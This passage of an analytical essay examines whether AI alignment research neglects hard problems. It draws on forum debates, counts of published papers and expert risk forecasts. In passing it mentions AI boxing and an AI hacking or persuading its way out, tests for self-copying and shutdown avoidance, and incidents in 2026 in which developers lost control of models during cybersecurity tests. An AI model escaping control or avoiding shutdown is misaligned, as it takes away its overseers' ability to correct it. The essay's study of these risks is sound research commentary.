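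Another commenter, a self-described outsider, was sometimes half-tempted to call all theoretical work streetlighting too, because it is easy to prove things about a simplified model that leaves out the awkward parts of the real world. The mathematics then makes claims about future AI look more rigorous than they are. The commenter suggested that physicists may do well on hard problems because they can test their theories by experiment. String theorists mostly cannot, and their field has produced beautiful mathematics and a long argument about whether to keep funding it. The commenter admitted that the charge against theoretical work was unfair and that they did not fully endorse it. Someone else made a similar case without that qualification, arguing that the community's greatest mistake had been waiting so long to start experimenting on real models.

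Defenders of theory replied that all sciences simplify. The theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate almost any function, for example, also ignores the limits of real computers. Researchers looking for deception inside a model also need some idea of what it would look like there, and working that out is partly theoretical. These are good reasons to do some theory, but they do not show that the existing theoretical work would help. Each side accused the other of choosing work where success is easy to see, whether a good experimental result or a completed proof.

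Thomas Kwa, another critic, argued that most theorists must be wrong about which part of alignment is hard, because they contradict one another. The lists of hard problems that Wentworth cited all differ, and Christiano had written a list of 27 points about his disagreements with Yudkowsky. A theorist who persists bravely may therefore spend years on an irrelevant problem or a hopeless approach, and Kwa guessed that this had historically been as big a problem as streetlighting. That is only a guess, but his argument weakens the inference from "this problem is hard" to "this is the problem that matters".

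Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had helped organize ILIAD, had mixed feelings about Wentworth's praise for it. He thought mathematical alignment research was neglected and might be crucial, but could easily come too late or fail. He defended several kinds of mainstream research, including debate, and thought demonstrations of dangerous behavior probably influenced policy more than long theoretical essays.

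One person replied to him that prosaic work was valuable but much less neglected than theory, so an additional researcher would do more good in theory. This is the strongest form of Wentworth's complaint in the discussion, because it could be true even if everyone doing prosaic work had chosen it for excellent reasons. The optimist and the pessimist could still disagree about how quickly returns fall in each area as more researchers join.

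### Is ease the reason for the imbalance?

No one in the discussion had measured how researchers divided their effort. One participant had met 100 to 200 people in AI safety over about two years and thought the vast majority were doing comfortable, tractable work. The theorist Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who shared many of Wentworth's concerns, suggested that more than 90% of safety funding went to people who did not seriously claim to be working on the main problem, but noted that his figure needed a citation. His opponent replied that nearly all the alignment researchers they knew did claim this, and that about 90% of them were doing work that looked useful for it. The opponent was speaking mainly about people at a few organizations, including Redwood Research, so both could be right about the people they knew.

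Kidd had figures on recruitment, which was one part of the explanation. In roughly the last four rounds of MATS, only about 20% of participants were undergraduates. In the most recent round, about half of those accepted were students of some kind and half were working professionals. Personal recommendations were the largest source of applicants, followed by posts on the social network X, introductory AI safety courses, LessWrong, 80,000 Hours and, in sixth place, AI safety student groups.

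These numbers are evidence against Wentworth's claim that student clubs supply most of the field, but they don't refute it. MATS is only one program, and someone who applies on a friend's recommendation may have first heard about alignment at a student club. The numbers also don't weaken his main explanation, since a professional who needs results to win the next grant faces the same pressure as Bob.

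Some researchers supported the selection explanation from their own experience. One thought nearly all junior researchers had incentives to keep churning out papers for longer than they should. This person had recently stopped, and said they would have stopped sooner if short grants had not required visible progress. Another had tried the hard version of the problem several times, alone and unfunded, for months at a time, and had burned out each time. These accounts show that the mechanism exists, but not how common the pressures are, because people who felt them were more likely to reply.

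Jan Kulveit guessed that a roughly equally central problem was the incentives around what he called the school of thought of Anthropic and Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety research. Kwa also thought harmful streetlighting came mostly from incentives, so he rejected Wentworth's remedy of recruiting more skilled people. A physicist who joined the field on a six-month grant would still need results to show after six months. Kulveit and Kwa both accepted that researchers choose what to work on partly for reasons other than importance, but they attributed this to funding, so changing the terms of grants might fix it.

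Wentworth's story about Carol met more resistance. The skeptic in the exchange with Benson-Tilsen asked whether such flinching happens, given that people in the field win respect for pointing out new difficulties. Benson-Tilsen answered that it certainly does, and recalled that five years earlier people had said almost openly that the real problems were too hard, that they needed to eat and have friends, and that they would work on something vaguely related to safety and see if they could get funding. The skeptic agreed that people sometimes choose a problem largely because it is tractable, but still doubted that they were flinching or being dishonest.

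Benson-Tilsen recalls people who said openly that they were avoiding the hard problem. They don't quite match Carol either, because she stops herself from noticing that she is avoiding it. If his account is accurate, it is evidence of measurability bias in the strict sense, because these people chose work that their own view of the risk did not support.

### Is ease a good enough reason?

Kwa accepted that many researchers choose problems they can make progress on, but saw nothing wrong with this in most cases. He considered what Wentworth called streetlighting an efficient way to set priorities by tractability, and a problem only if researchers can't also take relevance into account.

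About a year later, LessWrong readers reviewed posts from 2024 as part of the forum's annual vote on the best ones. Kwa gave *The Field of AI Alignment* a score of minus four and stood by his earlier criticism. He thought the texts linked in the essay did not explain Wentworth's position well enough, and he read most of the essay as a complaint that the average researcher did not share Wentworth's taste for approaches borrowed from physics. He did agree that people at AI companies have incentives to believe alignment is easy. *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* included his review among those its author found particularly interesting.

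A researcher's taste is partly a set of unspoken predictions about which problems can be solved and which results will last, so it is not a wholly separate explanation from bias or disagreement about risk. When taste affects priorities, those predictions can be right or wrong, like any other view about tractability. If Wentworth just enjoys mathematics more than running experiments, that explains what he works on but gives nobody else a reason to work on it.

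Another reviewer rated the essay +4 and praised its account of flinching, but questioned one of the essay's assumptions. Wentworth treats alignment as a field that exists to solve one big problem, so he judges each project by whether it leads toward the solution. The reviewer thought researchers could also do great work by pursuing deep scientific understanding, guided by curiosity and a well-developed sense of what is interesting. On that view, someone like Carol might be right to turn to a question she can make progress on, even if she can't say how the answer will help.

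A third reviewer objected to diagnosing opponents' mental failings at all, and found the proposal to recruit smarter people uninteresting.

### Can ease change what people believe about the risk?

Researchers may work on an easy problem because they are biased or because they are honestly optimistic about risk, but the work itself could also make them optimistic. Benson-Tilsen argued that flinching from a hard problem distorts a researcher's other beliefs as well as changing what they work on.

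He gave the example of a person attached to *AI boxing*, the idea of keeping a dangerous AI isolated from the outside world. At first this person says that no AI could break out. When told that a very capable AI might hack its way out or talk someone into releasing it, the person protects the plan by no longer believing that AI could ever be that capable. They then can't see the flaw in other plans that a sufficiently capable AI would defeat, such as releasing AI systems in stages and recalling any that misbehave.

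Wentworth had a different impression from his own conversations. He thought people mostly protect the belief that their research is valuable. When he explains why a line of work won't be enough, they rarely deny the problem he describes. They say the work is still worth doing, will be part of a larger solution, or will be a step toward something better. Benson-Tilsen said this matched about half of his experience.

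In the terms of the earlier model, Benson-Tilsen describes people whose estimate of importance has shifted, and Wentworth describes people who have come to overestimate what their work achieves. Suppose a pessimist who thinks 20% of the risk lies in M, the measurable area, takes a job there. After a few years he thinks 50% of it does, only because he likes the work. By his new estimate, the best split gives M 48 units instead of 20. If his estimate rises to 80%, he will want the optimist's split, which he would once have called a serious waste.

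At every stage, the effort he wants to give M matches what he believes at the time, so by definition he never shows measurability bias. But ease of study still led him to his position. His optimism is sincere, and only evidence about how his beliefs changed could distinguish him from an optimist who started from the data.

The beliefs in a field can shift in this way even if no individual changes their mind. Suppose that, of the 100 newcomers in the earlier example, the 50 in the easy area were all optimists and the 50 in the hard area were all pessimists. After two years, 94% of those who remained would be optimists. A survey of the field would find near-consensus about where the danger lay, because most of the people who disagreed would have left for lack of results. Sam's choice of advisers similarly gives influence to one of two views that people already held.

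Pessimism can also push people toward optimism. Vanessa Kosoy, a theorist who shares Wentworth's interest in the field's foundations, thought MIRI's declaration that it had more or less failed had persuaded many people that research like MIRI's was hopeless. If MIRI was right, everyone was doomed whatever they did, so people had a practical reason to assume it was wrong. This can be a sensible way to choose what to work on, but it distorts people's judgment when they start treating the assumption as a prediction.

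Nobody knows how often any of this happens. Wentworth and Benson-Tilsen were reporting impressions from conversations in which they told other people that those people's research was inadequate. An honest researcher who believes in gradual progress would also reply that the work is a step toward something better, and would remain unpersuaded.

Benson-Tilsen went on to agree with this reply up to a point. He thought that working on approachable problems is a good way to run a large scientific project before anyone understands the subject, and that the alignment field of 2024 would eventually solve the real problems this way, even if all the world's computers disappeared, as long as researchers kept trying. But he expected this to take a very long time, and alignment has a deadline. He also thought it would require understanding aspects of minds that nobody has yet conceived of, and that people's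 distorted beliefs kept them from seeing these aspects.

Benson-Tilsen conceded that he expected researchers to reach the hard problems from the easy ones if they had enough time, whereas the drunk in the joke will never find his keys under the streetlight. Someone who expects powerful AI in forty years could accept everything else Benson-Tilsen believes and still be comfortable with how the field divides its effort. So could someone who expects it in five years but thinks AI systems will do most of the remaining research. These disagreements are about timelines and how much researchers can learn from the easy problems, and they would remain even if no researcher were biased.

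### What does a motive prove?

Wentworth thought it hardly mattered which justification Carol gave, because if someone argued her out of one, she would find another. This makes his explanation very hard to test, since it fits whether she answers an objection or ignores it. The skeptic in the discussion thought that if prosaic research were as hopeless as Wentworth believed, he ought to be able to convince good researchers of this, and was fairly sure that he couldn't. Flinching could explain one failure to persuade, but the skeptic found it surprising that so many people would flinch from valid arguments against so many different kinds of research.

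One of Carol's justifications, that near-term AI could solve the harder problems, is essentially Leike's plan at Anthropic. Carol might adopt it because she is afraid of starting from scratch, while Leike might have reached it by weighing the alternatives. Their reasons don't change the plan's chance of working, so an objection to it has to address the plan rather than why someone adopted it.

Arguments from motive can also be turned on the people who make them. Oldenziel did this in a parody of the story about Sam. In the parody, a physicist turned alignment researcher, called John "for no particular reason", needs an essay about the failure of alignment research, perhaps to distract from the lack of experiments behind his own work. He could engage carefully with other people's research, which would mean understanding it, but he chooses to dismiss it provocatively from his armchair. Another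 commenter quoted Wentworth's remark that nobody was going to write the essay any other way, and added, "Speaking about streetlighting…". The commenter seemed to be accusing Wentworth of streetlighting too, since the full argument would have been long and difficult and he had written the part he could finish.

The parody shows that anyone can tell such a story, though some stories may be more likely than others. People at AI companies may lose money and influence if they conclude that their employer should stop, whereas a theorist on a small grant has less money at stake. But someone who has spent ten years on a theory would like it to be necessary, and people in a small group can win respect by being more pessimistic than outsiders. Kosoy thought MIRI had made important progress but had suffered from being something of an echo chamber. A fair accuser would have to ask the same questions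 about both groups.

Even a correct accusation about motive shows less than accusers tend to assume. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that debate is a promising line of research and then asks Bob. If Bob is a good judge, he might call it promising 90% of the time when it is and 30% of the time when it isn't, so his endorsement should raise the outsider's estimate to 75%. If the outsider then learns that Bob's salary depends on debate and that he would have called it promising 90% of the time either way, his endorsement is no longer evidence, and the estimate should go back to 50% but no lower.

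The outsider's confidence in debate should not fall below 50%, because Bob's motive is no evidence against debate. Lowering it further would take an objection to the method itself, like those Wentworth and Soares tried to supply in the texts the essay linked to. Likewise, if Wentworth would have called prosaic alignment useless whatever it had achieved, his verdict should not count against it, but his arguments might still be good.

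Motives matter most to people who can't evaluate the research themselves. A funder who can't judge work on interpretability or the mathematics of agents has to trust someone, so it helps to know who has a stake in the answer. Researchers in the field can read the work. One commenter, who shared Wentworth's worry that theory was being neglected, complained that Wentworth and his allies seldom did this and kept repeating the same general objection instead. In the commenter's experience, prosaic researchers were often willing to discuss how their project might fail, and even to change its direction, when the critic knew its details.

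Wentworth was not hopeful about that. He said he could imagine changing about one big part of his own view of AI and arriving at roughly Christiano's view, or Yudkowsky's, so his disagreements with them were ordinary ones about risk. But when he read the case for AI control, he felt that there was no view of AI behind the words at all. He had recently published a detailed criticism of control research, and he expected it to lead almost nobody to do anything useful.

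## What can counts of published papers show about neglected risks?

The people who argued about Wentworth's essay had to guess how the field divided its effort. Several research groups have since counted published papers. Three of these groups accuse AI researchers of neglecting important risks, but each uses a different standard for which risks are important.

### Comparing papers with lawsuits

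For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. They then used a keyword search, checked with a language model, to identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability.

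Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words related to eight high-stakes subjects, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. These subjects accounted for 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers. They concluded that companies severely neglect the risks of AI in everyday use.

These percentages are shares of all research on generative AI, not just safety research. Strauss and colleagues split the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. By that count, companies produced 1,527 papers, of which only 255 were about safety and 67 matched a high-stakes subject. Universities produced 3,578 papers, of which 217 matched. A company that published twice as many papers on making its models faster could nearly halve its percentage without doing less work on everyday harms.

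Many of the matching papers weren't about safety either. Only 18% of the finance papers were, since a paper on predicting share prices with a language model would also match. The safety percentages that Strauss and colleagues give for each subject suggest that roughly 110 of the 284 matches were safety papers, or about 16% of all the safety papers in the adjusted count. That may still be too little, but it is much more than 4%.

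Some gaps remain whichever total one uses. Companies published about six papers on behavioral risks such as persuasion and flattery, and universities published about 16. None covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. However, companies devoted about twice as large a share of their papers to hallucinations and other errors as universities did.

Strauss and colleagues decide what deserves study partly by looking at lawsuits. Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, faced claims that its bots had encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, and nearly 30 suits accused AI developers of infringing copyright. A lawsuit is at least evidence that someone believes a harm has already happened and will make an effort to prove it.

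But some harms are much easier to sue over than others. A copyright holder can identify the work, the loss and the company responsible, while someone who slowly loses a skill may not notice. A catastrophe that hasn't happened yet has no plaintiffs, so ranking risks by lawsuits gives it no weight, however likely it is. Strauss and colleagues have a better standard in the companies' own assessments. The companies treat persuasion and misinformation as serious risks there, so they can't easily reply that they view those risks differently.

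### Ten papers out of 18,000

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading machine learning and language processing conferences from 2022 to 2025 for research on how AI affects its users' minds. In 2025 these conferences published about 18,000 papers, more than 2,000 of them on AI safety. Ten dealt with threats to cognition or mental health. Across all four years, the search found two papers on addiction to AI and none on *deskilling*, the loss of skills that people stop practicing because AI does the work.

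They didn't check the search results by hand. Their published word list for deskilling contains only "offload", "deskill" and "skill degradation", although they used more targeted terms for the conference papers. Such a search could easily miss a paper about students learning less when AI helps them. But even if it missed nine out of ten relevant papers, the true number for 2025 would be 100, or about 0.6% of the total, so these subjects were almost certainly rare at the conferences.

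Chalkidis and Søgaard think these risks deserve more attention because so many people use AI for personal support and early studies have found signs of harm. In one survey of Reddit posts, therapy and companionship ranked as the most common use of generative AI in 2025. Budzyń and colleagues found that doctors became worse at colonoscopies after continuous exposure to AI assistance. As Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge, most of the other evidence comes from surveys in which people describe themselves only once. Such surveys can't easily show whether heavy use of AI makes people lonely or lonely people use AI heavily.

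The studies they cite also show a limit of their count. Budzyń and colleagues published in a medical journal, and other work on deskilling and addiction appeared in psychology and marketing journals or at conferences on how people use computers. A search of machine-learning conferences misses all of this work. It shows that machine-learning researchers seldom study these harms, which matters if the remedy is to train models differently, but it can't show that scientists as a whole have ignored them.

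### One set of papers, two opposite charges

Silva and Oduro's count in *Whose Safety?* is the largest of the three. They had language models classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences using their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. That year they overtook papers on AI ethics, which deals with harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Silva and Oduro defined safety narrowly, as work on very capable systems and on dangers such as misuse and loss of control, because leading AI companies use a similar definition in their safety policies.

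Silva and Oduro argue that safety research neglects harm to Black people. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race and none names a Black community. Only 11% mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Silva and Oduro judge the field against the harms that other researchers have documented in health care, hiring and speech recognition, and against its claim to protect all of humanity.

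Their definitions put most work on racial bias under ethics, which makes part of this result inevitable. So they also checked the wording of all 254 papers focused on race, whatever their field. Only three used safety terms to describe the racial harm. Several of the others found that safety measures, such as filters for toxic language, harm speakers of African American English.

Someone worried about catastrophe could use the same data to make the opposite charge. Only 28 of the safety papers, or 1.3%, dealt with AI control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. Over the same six years, the ten conferences published 1,778 papers on fairness and discrimination, more than 60 times as many. Silva and Oduro themselves note how little of the research addresses the catastrophes that supposedly motivate the field.

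This seems to contradict Strauss and colleagues, who blame concern about existential risk for drawing research away from everyday harms. The findings seem to conflict partly because people can disagree about which papers count as work on catastrophe. Many safety researchers would include scalable oversight, which helps people supervise AI whose work is hard to check, or agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems. Some would include interpretability because they hope to use it to detect deception. The table shows how much Silva and Oduro's totals change under different groupings. Only the first row uses their own grouping.

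| What counts as work on catastrophe | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability tests, biological risk | 28 | 1% |
| The above, plus deliberately faulty models, monitoring, scalable oversight, multi-agent safety and agent foundations | 218 | 10% |
| The above, plus interpretability | 979 | 45% |
| The above, plus alignment training | 1,377 | 63% |

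A reader can't determine from the abstracts which row is right. In 37% of the safety papers, the abstract describes no harm, so a reader can't tell whether the researchers were worried about a takeover or a rude chatbot, or were only interested in a puzzle.

Percentages can also make a stable area look as if it is shrinking. Agent foundations went from six papers in 2020 to about eight in 2025, but its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. The share fell because the total number of safety papers grew from 34 to 1,282, and nearly all the growth was in other areas. Someone who shares Wentworth's concerns might mistakenly take the falling share as proof that researchers were abandoning theory.

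### How much depends on the definition of safety?

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, counted 6,442 papers at 12 conferences over roughly the same years: 2,874 purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 that mixed the two. Silva and Oduro, by contrast, found nearly twice as many ethics papers as safety papers.

The main reason is that Roytburg and Miller used a broader definition of safety, which included general work on making AI reliable. Silva and Oduro could match 1,882 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety. Under the narrower definition, only 27% of these still counted as safety papers, while 31% counted as reliability research and 32% as ordinary machine learning. An accuser can therefore make safety look well staffed or understaffed by choosing a definition, without miscounting any papers.

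Keyword searches also introduce errors. When Roytburg and Miller tested their keywords on papers they had labeled by hand, the search wrongly accepted 41% of unrelated papers as safety and 56% as ethics. They then checked the matches with a language model, which rejected nearly half of them. Chalkidis and Søgaard, who had no such second step, put safety's share of papers in 2025 at about 12%. That is almost double Silva and Oduro's figure, although the two sets of conferences overlap heavily. The difference probably comes partly from false matches and partly from their broader idea of safety.

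Language models handle context better, but some of their classifications are still debatable. Silva and Oduro repeated their classification with a second model. The two models agreed 98% of the time on which papers to keep at the first stage, but only 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was a main goal of the paper. Most papers passed this test, so much of the agreement on it could have been due to chance. Corrected for chance, it was 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement. When the models disagreed about a paper's main goals, one of the researchers read the abstract and sided with the original model in 29 of 34 cases. Nobody checked the cases where the models agreed, although both could have been wrong.

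Despite these problems, counts of published papers do show that safety research has grown. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that safety's share of papers at three large machine-learning conferences rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. The exact share depends on the definition of safety research, but two separate counts found that it had grown more than tenfold.

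### Work that never becomes a conference paper

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, note that new safety research often comes out as preprints and blog posts. Leike and Hubinger, for example, published their disagreement about Anthropic's models as blog posts, which a search of conference proceedings would miss. For their comparison of safety and ethics, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added preprints from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

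Counts of conference papers miss some work on catastrophic risks because they exclude the technical documents that AI developers release with their models. This is a serious problem for the claim that such risks are almost absent from research. Silva and Oduro found one conference paper on biological risk in six years. But when Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the technical documents of seven AI developers, they found growing attention to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

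Companies also keep some work secret. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) points out that publishing the details of a safeguard can help people get around it. Strauss and colleagues suspect less admirable motives too, since evidence of harm from a company's product could help someone sue the company. Strauss and colleagues also found that several institutions published less in 2024 than in 2023. The fall was especially steep at Google DeepMind, which may have been holding back results from competitors.

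Secrecy distorts a count most when it affects some areas more than others. Suppose a company has 40 people working on interpretability, who publish 40 papers a year, and 40 people building safeguards against misuse, who publish four. Someone judging effort by papers would conclude that 91% of it goes to interpretability, when the true share is half.

Delaney, Guest and Williams therefore considered the companies' incentives as well as their papers. They singled out three areas where companies had published little and had weak reasons to do more. One was multi-agent safety, which deals with dangers from AI systems interacting with each other. Later counts support them. Silva and Oduro found 19 papers on multi-agent safety among 2,182, and Strauss and colleagues found agent safety notably absent from the companies' work. The gap is more believable because these researchers used different definitions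 and sources.

When a company doesn't publish its work, nobody outside can check it or build on it, and counts of published papers do capture that problem. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderating and filtering what AI systems produce. Companies clearly do filter their products, so this count is a poor measure of how hard they work at it, but it does suggest that outsiders know very little about how well the filters work.

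Some published papers matter far more than others. In Strauss and colleagues' data, companies wrote 30% of the papers on generative AI but received 60% of the citations. Citation counts can also be unreliable. OpenAI's papers had 17,709 citations in the data, but Strauss and colleagues noticed that the data seemed to be missing one OpenAI paper with about 13,000 more.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) counts publications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its author wants companies to devote a very high share of their research to safety, and a low count would have helped make that case. But in the forum version, the author warns that the count, though accurate, measures something that may have little connection to what readers really want to know.

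### Do the patterns reveal a motive?

Counts of published papers are good evidence that some areas receive a large share of the work, which is the first part of a streetlight accusation. They are much weaker evidence that researchers chose those areas because they were easy.

The best evidence that safety researchers choose problems because they are easy to study is how heavily their papers rely on automated metrics. Strauss and colleagues explain that this could leave gaps because someone has to label every item in a benchmark in advance, so benchmarks test for problems that researchers already know how to measure. *Whose Safety?* found automated metrics in 94% of safety papers and 69% of ethics papers. Ethics papers are also about ten times as likely to include studies of people.

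But a researcher's threat model also affects which methods they choose. Someone who thinks the danger lies in what a model might do will test the model, while one who thinks it lies in how employers use the model will study employers. The first researcher would use more automated metrics than the second even if both found every method equally easy.

The change in topics over time is just as ambiguous. Work on attacking, constraining and testing models grew from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025, as companies released chatbots to the public. Researchers may have taken up this work because chatbots were convenient to experiment on, because chatbots created new ways for people to misuse AI, or both.

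Chalkidis and Søgaard propose five causes for the neglect they found:

- Companies first address the risks that the law requires them to address.
- They also favor work that makes their products more useful and trustworthy.
- Some harms are more tangible than others. An insulting sentence is there on the screen, while a declining skill is hard to notice.
- Researchers under pressure to publish choose problems where they expect quick progress.
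- Universities follow the AI industry's interests because it has most of the money and computing power.

The third and fourth causes amount to a streetlight accusation. Chalkidis and Søgaard say that their list of causes relies heavily on their own perception, and their data fit the third cause, tangibility, poorly. They describe violent or sexual content as easy to identify and false information as harder, because checking it can take elaborate research. If tangibility decided what people studied, there should be more papers on harmful content than on false information. But false information was one of the two most popular subjects, and harmful content came fourth out of five.

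They can explain this by their second cause, since customers want accurate answers. But with five causes and only five broad areas of risk, they could explain almost any ranking. Stoeger and colleagues could test such explanations for genes, but nobody has yet taken a long list of AI risks, rated how easy each is to study and how important it is, and compared the ratings with the number of papers on each.

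The other two studies mainly blame factors other than how easy a risk is to study. Strauss and colleagues point to commercial incentives and to a philosophy centered on existential risk. Silva and Oduro trace the neglect of Black people to the intellectual history of the safety movement, including ideas about intelligence that they connect with eugenics. If either explanation is right, the neglect could continue even if the overlooked harms became easy to measure reliably.

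### Would another paper on the neglected risk do more good?

None of the counts can show that additional effort would do more good in a neglected area. If a perfect count found that 72% of a field's effort went to the measurable area in the earlier two-area model, the optimist would be almost satisfied. The pessimist would say that the other area was getting about a third of the effort it needed.

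A low count may also reflect a sensible judgment that research papers are the wrong remedy. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest technical measures against deskilling and addiction, such as chatbots that ask users to think through a problem or that shut down after a set time. But they doubt companies would adopt these voluntarily, since people would probably use the products less, so they also call for public information campaigns and regulation. If they are right about the companies, a law requiring time limits might help more than a large number of new conference papers about them.

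Roytburg and Miller describe two arguments that do address where effort should go. In the "distraction" argument, critics of safety research say the focus on unlikely catastrophes takes money and attention away from people AI is already harming. In the "scoping" argument, critics of ethics research say its recommendations are too broad for engineers to put into practice. The distraction argument is mainly about importance, including the moral question of which harms count, and the scoping argument is about tractability. Roytburg and Miller don't try to settle either argument.

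Published papers show that safety and ethics researchers, who could argue about which risks are neglected, seldom work together. Among authors with at least two papers, 83% of collaborations were within one field. The fields are less separate than that figure suggests. A chain of at most five collaborations connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random. The figure was 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure they were slightly less connected to one another than to safety researchers.

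Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at the arguments in 1,780 safety papers and 1,775 ethics papers. They assembled the two collections separately, so the nearly equal totals don't measure how much effort each field receives. They used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' concerns. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged from the other field, though many of these mentioned it in passing.

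Only 32 papers openly rejected the other field's approach, and most of them came from ethics. Some argued that fears about losing control of AI assume abilities that deployed systems often lack, while others argued that talk of future catastrophe hides the harm AI is doing now. Another 59 papers tried to connect the two fields' problems, for example by using a training method from safety research to ask whose values an AI should follow.

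It would be unfair to infer bias from the lack of an explanation in the other papers, because scientists rarely use a paper to defend their choice of field. A biologist writing about one gene doesn't usually explain why she isn't studying another. Published papers therefore contain little about how AI researchers rank the risks, and anyone who wants to know has to ask the researchers.

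## How far apart are experts on which AI risks are large?

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a large panel about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's three groups: experts such as computer scientists and economists, *superforecasters* (people whose past predictions were unusually accurate), and members of the public.

### What the panel expected in 2026

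The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports its panel's forecasts from May and June 2026. The median expert gives a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gives 70%, and the public gives 35%.

The institute also asked about a far larger catastrophe, in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The experts gave separate forecasts for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

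| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A disagreement about danger can therefore be a disagreement about how fast AI will progress. Suppose two experts accept the last column and think these are the only possible scenarios, but one gives rapid progress an 80% chance and the other 20%. The first will put the risk by 2100 at 8.4% and the second at 3.6%. The panelists also disagreed about how society would react. In their written explanations, some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before any disaster could kill a tenth of humanity.

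A month earlier the panel had forecast the arrival of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). The Forecasting Research Institute defined this as, roughly, AI that outperforms a very good professional at nearly all non-physical work and costs at most five times as much. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If so, the median expert expects it around 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039 and a three-in-four chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a middle year of 2047. The range from 2039 to 2065 reflects a typical expert's own uncertainty. Neither that range nor the medians for catastrophe show how much the experts disagree with one another.

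The groups differed more about the near future. The institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median answer was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. All three dates may be too late. The experts expected the best AI at the end of 2026 to manage 3.4-hour tasks. Before the survey closed, METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

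Superforecasters gave the highest chance of a particular harm event, but they were also the most optimistic about AI in general. Among them, 69.8% expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public.

All these forecasts were made before the incidents later in 2026 in which developers lost control of advanced models during cybersecurity tests. The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed the national security community that year, also before the incidents, and acknowledges in *Safety Takes a Back Seat* that they would surely have influenced the answers.

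### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute tested whether people who disagree about AI risk would come closer to agreeing if they studied it together. It recruited 11 "concerned" participants, all specialists, and 11 "skeptics", of whom nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. Over eight weeks they read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

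At the start of the project, the median skeptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. The Forecasting Research Institute notes in its summary of the full report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, that many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments. The journal *Risk Analysis* published an article on the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025.

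The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by about 2030 and would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. But the institute calculated that even one of the best cruxes would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points that separated the median pair. The questions most useful to the concerned participants tended to be about progress in alignment research, while those most useful to the skeptics tended to be about lethal technologies and AI systems seen seeking power.

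The groups agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human thinking in nearly all economically important work by 2100. They also gave similar chances, 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic in 2450. A skeptic with that timetable could reasonably leave much of the work on these risks to later generations.

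The concerned participants said they would worry less if years of progress went by without evaluators finding dangerous abilities. Someone thoroughly pessimistic about measurement would instead suspect that the tests had missed those abilities. The skeptics, who distrusted long theoretical arguments, said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. Both groups therefore gave some weight to tests of actual systems, although their estimates of the risk differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

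The institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed strongly, so the initial gap of 25 points is a poor guide to how far apart experts usually are. Their failure to converge is better evidence, because a larger group had also failed to converge. In 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters took part in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which rewarded them for sharing their best arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion.

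Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments probably doesn't explain the disagreement, at least among the 22. The institute points to broader assumptions: skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fate of less intelligent species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. The institute leaves open how much personality and motivated reasoning contributed.

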